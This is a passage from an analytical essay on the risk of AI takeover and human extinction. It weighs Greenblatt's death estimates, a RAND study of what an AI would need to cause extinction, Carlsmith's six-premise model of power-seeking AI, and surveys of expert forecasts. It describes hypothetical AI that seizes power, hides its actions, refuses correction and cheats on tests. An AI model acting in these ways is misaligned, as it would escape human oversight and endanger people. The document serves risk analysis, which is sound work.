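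Christiano has the stronger argument about how much an AI would give up by sparing people, since neither the sunlight nor the delay would matter much to an AI that wanted them to live. But a small concern for people could easily be too vague to protect anyone in particular. A person who likes dogs in general may still have an old one put down and buy a puppy. Studying present AI systems can't show how a superintelligence would interpret its concern for people, because none of these systems has had the power to replace anyone.

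### Greenblatt's estimates

MIRI, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, holds that if researchers built superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people on average, with around a 25% chance of extinction.

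By a takeover he means that misaligned AIs seize practically all power, without getting it through deals that they mostly honour. He counts as dead anyone whom the AI changes, without informed consent, into a very different person. Extinction means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. His estimates come from three causes:

| Cause of death | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction |
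|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% on average, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| An active wish to kill people or change them drastically | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly a quarter. In the other three-quarters of cases, he thinks about 35% of people would die, so the average share of people killed is:

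0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

A takeover might kill anywhere from almost nobody to almost everybody, and that figure is an average over those possibilities. Greenblatt isn't predicting that half the population would survive.

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from the hope of a reward. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed expensive, or be locked in a race with other AIs. It might also never get around to it, as people and organisations often neglect cheap things that they would quite like to do. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is:

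0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He also gives a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, one it would use more than a thousandth of its resources to act on. That lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result slightly, to 72%.

The 85% figure greatly affects the result, and nobody knows how to measure it. A reader who shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions puts it at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. With the reader's figures, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls to 8–12%. The reader argues that an AI could care about people in the right way only if its developers had got many things right, and in that case it probably wouldn't have taken over.

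This is a good reason to expect an AI that seizes power to care less about people than AIs in general. But alignment can partly succeed. Developers might produce an AI that refuses correction but still cares somewhat about people, much as a dictator may refuse to give up power but not want his subjects dead.

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He also doubts that the exact numbers should affect what people do. He thinks people should try about as hard to prevent a takeover that would kill 25% of people as one that would kill 90%.

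### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025, a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, took up the narrower question of whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. The collapse of society did not count as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it.

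They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. They could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate changes to the climate, though causing it by either means would be immensely difficult. In a pandemic, for example, communities would isolate themselves, and a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species.

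According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the means to keep going after society collapsed. He adds that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but that somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

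The study is good evidence that a clever program could not easily wipe out humanity while people still ran the world, but weaker evidence about what would happen after a takeover. An AI that already controlled factories and armies, and no longer needed people to maintain its machines, would have most of what Vermeer lists. It would also have no deadline, so if it failed to reach a remote island in the first year, it could try again decades later.

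Taking control could require far fewer deaths than extinction. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. RAND's finding that extinction couldn't happen by accident is based on three familiar threats and doesn't cover an industry large enough to overheat the planet. Greenblatt considers such overheating the most likely way for a takeover to cause extinction, and it could happen even if the AI had no goal of killing people.

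### Alive but without power

Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people live comfortably under AI rule. The word "catastrophe" may seem odd here, because people could live well even if an AI left them very little of the Sun's energy. One billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

One reason to call AI control a catastrophe is that people's safety would depend entirely on the AI. If it misjudged what they needed or stopped protecting them, they could not overrule it or leave. Its successors might not protect people, who would have no role in checking them.

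People would also lose nearly everything that humanity might have achieved. Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the long-term future much worse even if nobody dies, because AIs with other aims would decide how to use the rest of the universe. Soares cares so much about this loss that he has spent little time on whether people would end up dead, kept in an alien zoo or living on a spare asteroid. Christiano says he cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, as well as whether people die.

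A commenter on Soares's post objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter thinks people are more likely to lose power but survive, so telling them they will almost certainly die would frighten them with the wrong prediction. The commenter compares this to climate activists claiming that everyone will die if governments miss an emissions target. Soares denies that he is misleading anyone, since he does expect people to die. He also suspects that many who say they care only about their own families would change their minds on reflection.

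People can object to permanent disempowerment even if they don't care about distant galaxies. A family that lives well on an estate can still mind that the owner may evict them at any time and that their children will never have a vote. People ruled this way by a human government could at least hope to outlive or overthrow their ruler, but an AI might never grow old and might not need their labour or loyalty.

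## How likely experts think it is

An AI would decide whether people live or die only if several earlier steps had already gone wrong. Experts' estimates of how likely that is range from well under 1% to 70%. The estimates differ partly because experts disagree about the danger and partly because they are answering different questions. For example, one person estimates the chance that everyone dies within three years, while another estimates the chance that humanity ever loses power.

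### Six premises multiplied together

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith split the danger into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier premises were true. The premises concern AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The AI must also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what it could do with power over people.

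| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build a version that wouldn't seek power against people's wishes than one that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
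| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the third premise, although he expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances. Developers need only an AI that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems first. He also gave 40% to the fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the defeat of humanity. Governments might respond to such damage by banning the systems responsible, but he thought a world that had let AI do that much harm would be in serious trouble.

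By an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so his 5% includes outcomes in which people stay alive. For a rough estimate of extinction, one can multiply his 5.4% chance of disempowerment by Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover kills everyone:

0.054 × 0.25 ≈ 0.014

That is about 1.4%, though the two writers define a takeover somewhat differently. Carlsmith's calculation doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and it leaves out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to seize power.

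In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but left the figures for the individual premises as they were. Changing two of them is enough to get there. Suppose that recent progress raises the first premise to 90%, and that the break-ins of 2026 raise the third to 60%:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11

Halving both of the 40% figures lowers the total to 1.3%, and doubling them raises it to 21%. Carlsmith's totals ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for all the premises. He admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

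### Too many steps, or steps that are too vague

Some critics think that multiplying many steps makes the answer too low. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to say that they are 99% sure of anything, so each extra step tends to pull the total down. If someone splits an event that is certain to happen into ten steps and gives each of them 90%, the result is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

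People may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. Two failures each have an 80% chance of happening if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each failure has a 50% chance overall, so somebody who treats them as unrelated will put the chance of both at 25%. The correct answer is higher, because the first failure is evidence that alignment is hard:

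0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, and that AI could seize power in ways that don't fit his premises. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. But he points out that some events do require many conditions, and that a forecast with fewer steps can hide them. He also got about 5% from a version with only three premises, though this is a weak check because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent with one another.

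The opposite worry is that vague premises make the answer too high. "Much harder" and "attractive to use" have no agreed test. Someone might accept the third premise because AI agents cheat on tests, then judge the later premises as if the third had established that AI will plot against people. Each number would look reasonable, but multiplying them wouldn't give the probability of any particular outcome. Carlsmith concedes that his premises aren't precise enough for formal forecasting, and that most of the people he discusses them with were already worried. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title uses the popular shorthand for "probability of doom", argues that people should examine the actual paths to disaster and the assumptions behind such numbers. Drawing on experience of environmental debates, it adds that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

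Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the total deserves less trust than the list of steps, which at least shows where people disagree. Luuk, for example, splits a catastrophic fast takeoff into six conditions without assigning them probabilities. He uses his point about slow physical tests against only one of them, the rapid discovery of new knowledge. A critic can answer that claim more directly than a bare estimate of 5%.

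### What AI researchers answer

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the best-known surveys of AI researchers took place in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

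AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the middle half of the answers between 1% and 25%. The median doubled in a little over a year, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many people probably answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

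AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. All the respondents answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

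The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When AI Impacts asked in the same survey when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written about the 2023 survey, also objects to the framing of the extinction question. In another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Somebody can believe in a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about disinformation, so the two studies are compatible, but they give very different impressions of the profession.

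Who is asked matters as much. Before a public event at Harvard University on the dangers of AI, audience members answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was the range from 40% to 60%. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already.

Language models give about the same estimate as the researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers. Their agreement with the researchers adds little evidence, because the models learned from human writing that includes discussions of the expert surveys. When the models reasoned for longer, their estimates hardly changed but became less certain.

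### Forecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that the superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the specialists' estimate as about 3%. After the groups had exchanged arguments for months, the specialists still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. No past case shows whether the specialists' greater knowledge of AI matters more here than the superforecasters' better record on other subjects.

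That tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In late spring 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to the Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The typical expert on the panel also expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, which may explain part of the gap between them.

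The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts from AI models too. In its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models search the web each week and estimate the chances of various disasters. The best models are nearly as accurate as superforecasters on a standard test, but nobody can check their predictions about the end of humanity that way.

An MIT study produced far higher numbers than the institute's panel. Its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. But the study counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so Hurricane Katrina would qualify.

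| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
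| MIT's experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| AI models, September 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |

### What individuals said in late 2026

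In early September 2026, several AI researchers voiced their fears publicly within a few days. Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Irish Times combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date and reported a forecast of more than 10% by 2030, a stronger claim than either man had made.

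Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, put the chance at roughly one in three. NDTV Profit reports that he called this an intuitive judgement, not the result of a model.

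| Person | Event | Time span or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Turner | Extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | None reported | About one in three |
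| Irving | Human extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Williams | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a joint slowdown | 70% |

Christiano's estimates are for loss of control, which people might survive, although Semafor quotes him as warning that "most people could die". The time spans matter just as much. Hinton's figure matches the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, but he gave it for ten years and the survey set no deadline. If a 10% risk per decade continued unchanged from 2026 to 2100, the total would be:

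1 − 0.9⁷·⁴ ≈ 0.54

These people are not a random sample, since researchers who think the danger negligible have little reason to announce a percentage. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, finds Coxon's account of the companies plausible but thinks he exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports his further point that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the fatal event to come. Knowing how to train a language model, for example, doesn't make someone an expert on pandemics. The insiders' knowledge is more relevant to the steps leading up to that event, because they have seen how unreleased models behave.

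### Whether such numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think all these estimates are too unreliable for public policy. They first argued this in 2024 and reposted the argument in September 2026 as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can justify a probability from records of similar accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because they understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction by AI have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory. In their view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence of whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which looks like a measurement when they express it as a percentage.

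Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to the public. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel. Their description fits Carlsmith's calculation well, because although the multiplication is correct, all six inputs are, as he says, his own judgements.

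Forecasters can usually learn from their mistakes, but the economist Tim Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that one can't test a forecast of extinction by setting a deadline and waiting. He sees more promise in predicting smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because people can observe whether those happen. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that she suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the pessimists, but she thinks the estimates differ so widely because "we are clueless".

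Defenders of such estimates reply that governments have to make a decision, and that allowing development to continue also assumes something about how dangerous it is, even if nobody states the odds. Carlsmith thinks a rough number is better than a phrase like "significant risk", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another 30%. Stating numbers at least lets people find out that they disagree.

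Some decisions may also need only a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction and cost the equivalent of 0.1% of the harm extinction would do. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%, because half of that is 0.1%. Every group in the 2022 tournament could accept it based on its typical estimate, including the superforecasters at 0.38%. If the precaution costs ten times as much, the risk has to be above 2%. The specialists, at 3%, would still take it, but the superforecasters wouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for expensive measures like this one, because the choice depends on which estimate is right, and nobody can show which one is.

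Even people who agree on the risk may want different policies. In the AI Impacts survey from December 2024, 34% of researchers said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which over half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

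A commenter on Hanania's article notes that some forecasters may also give low estimates because they expect governments to restrict AI. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their estimates as a reason not to restrict it. Forecasters could prevent this mistake by giving one estimate with restrictions and another without. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its AI models a similar pair of questions, about how the risk would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected.
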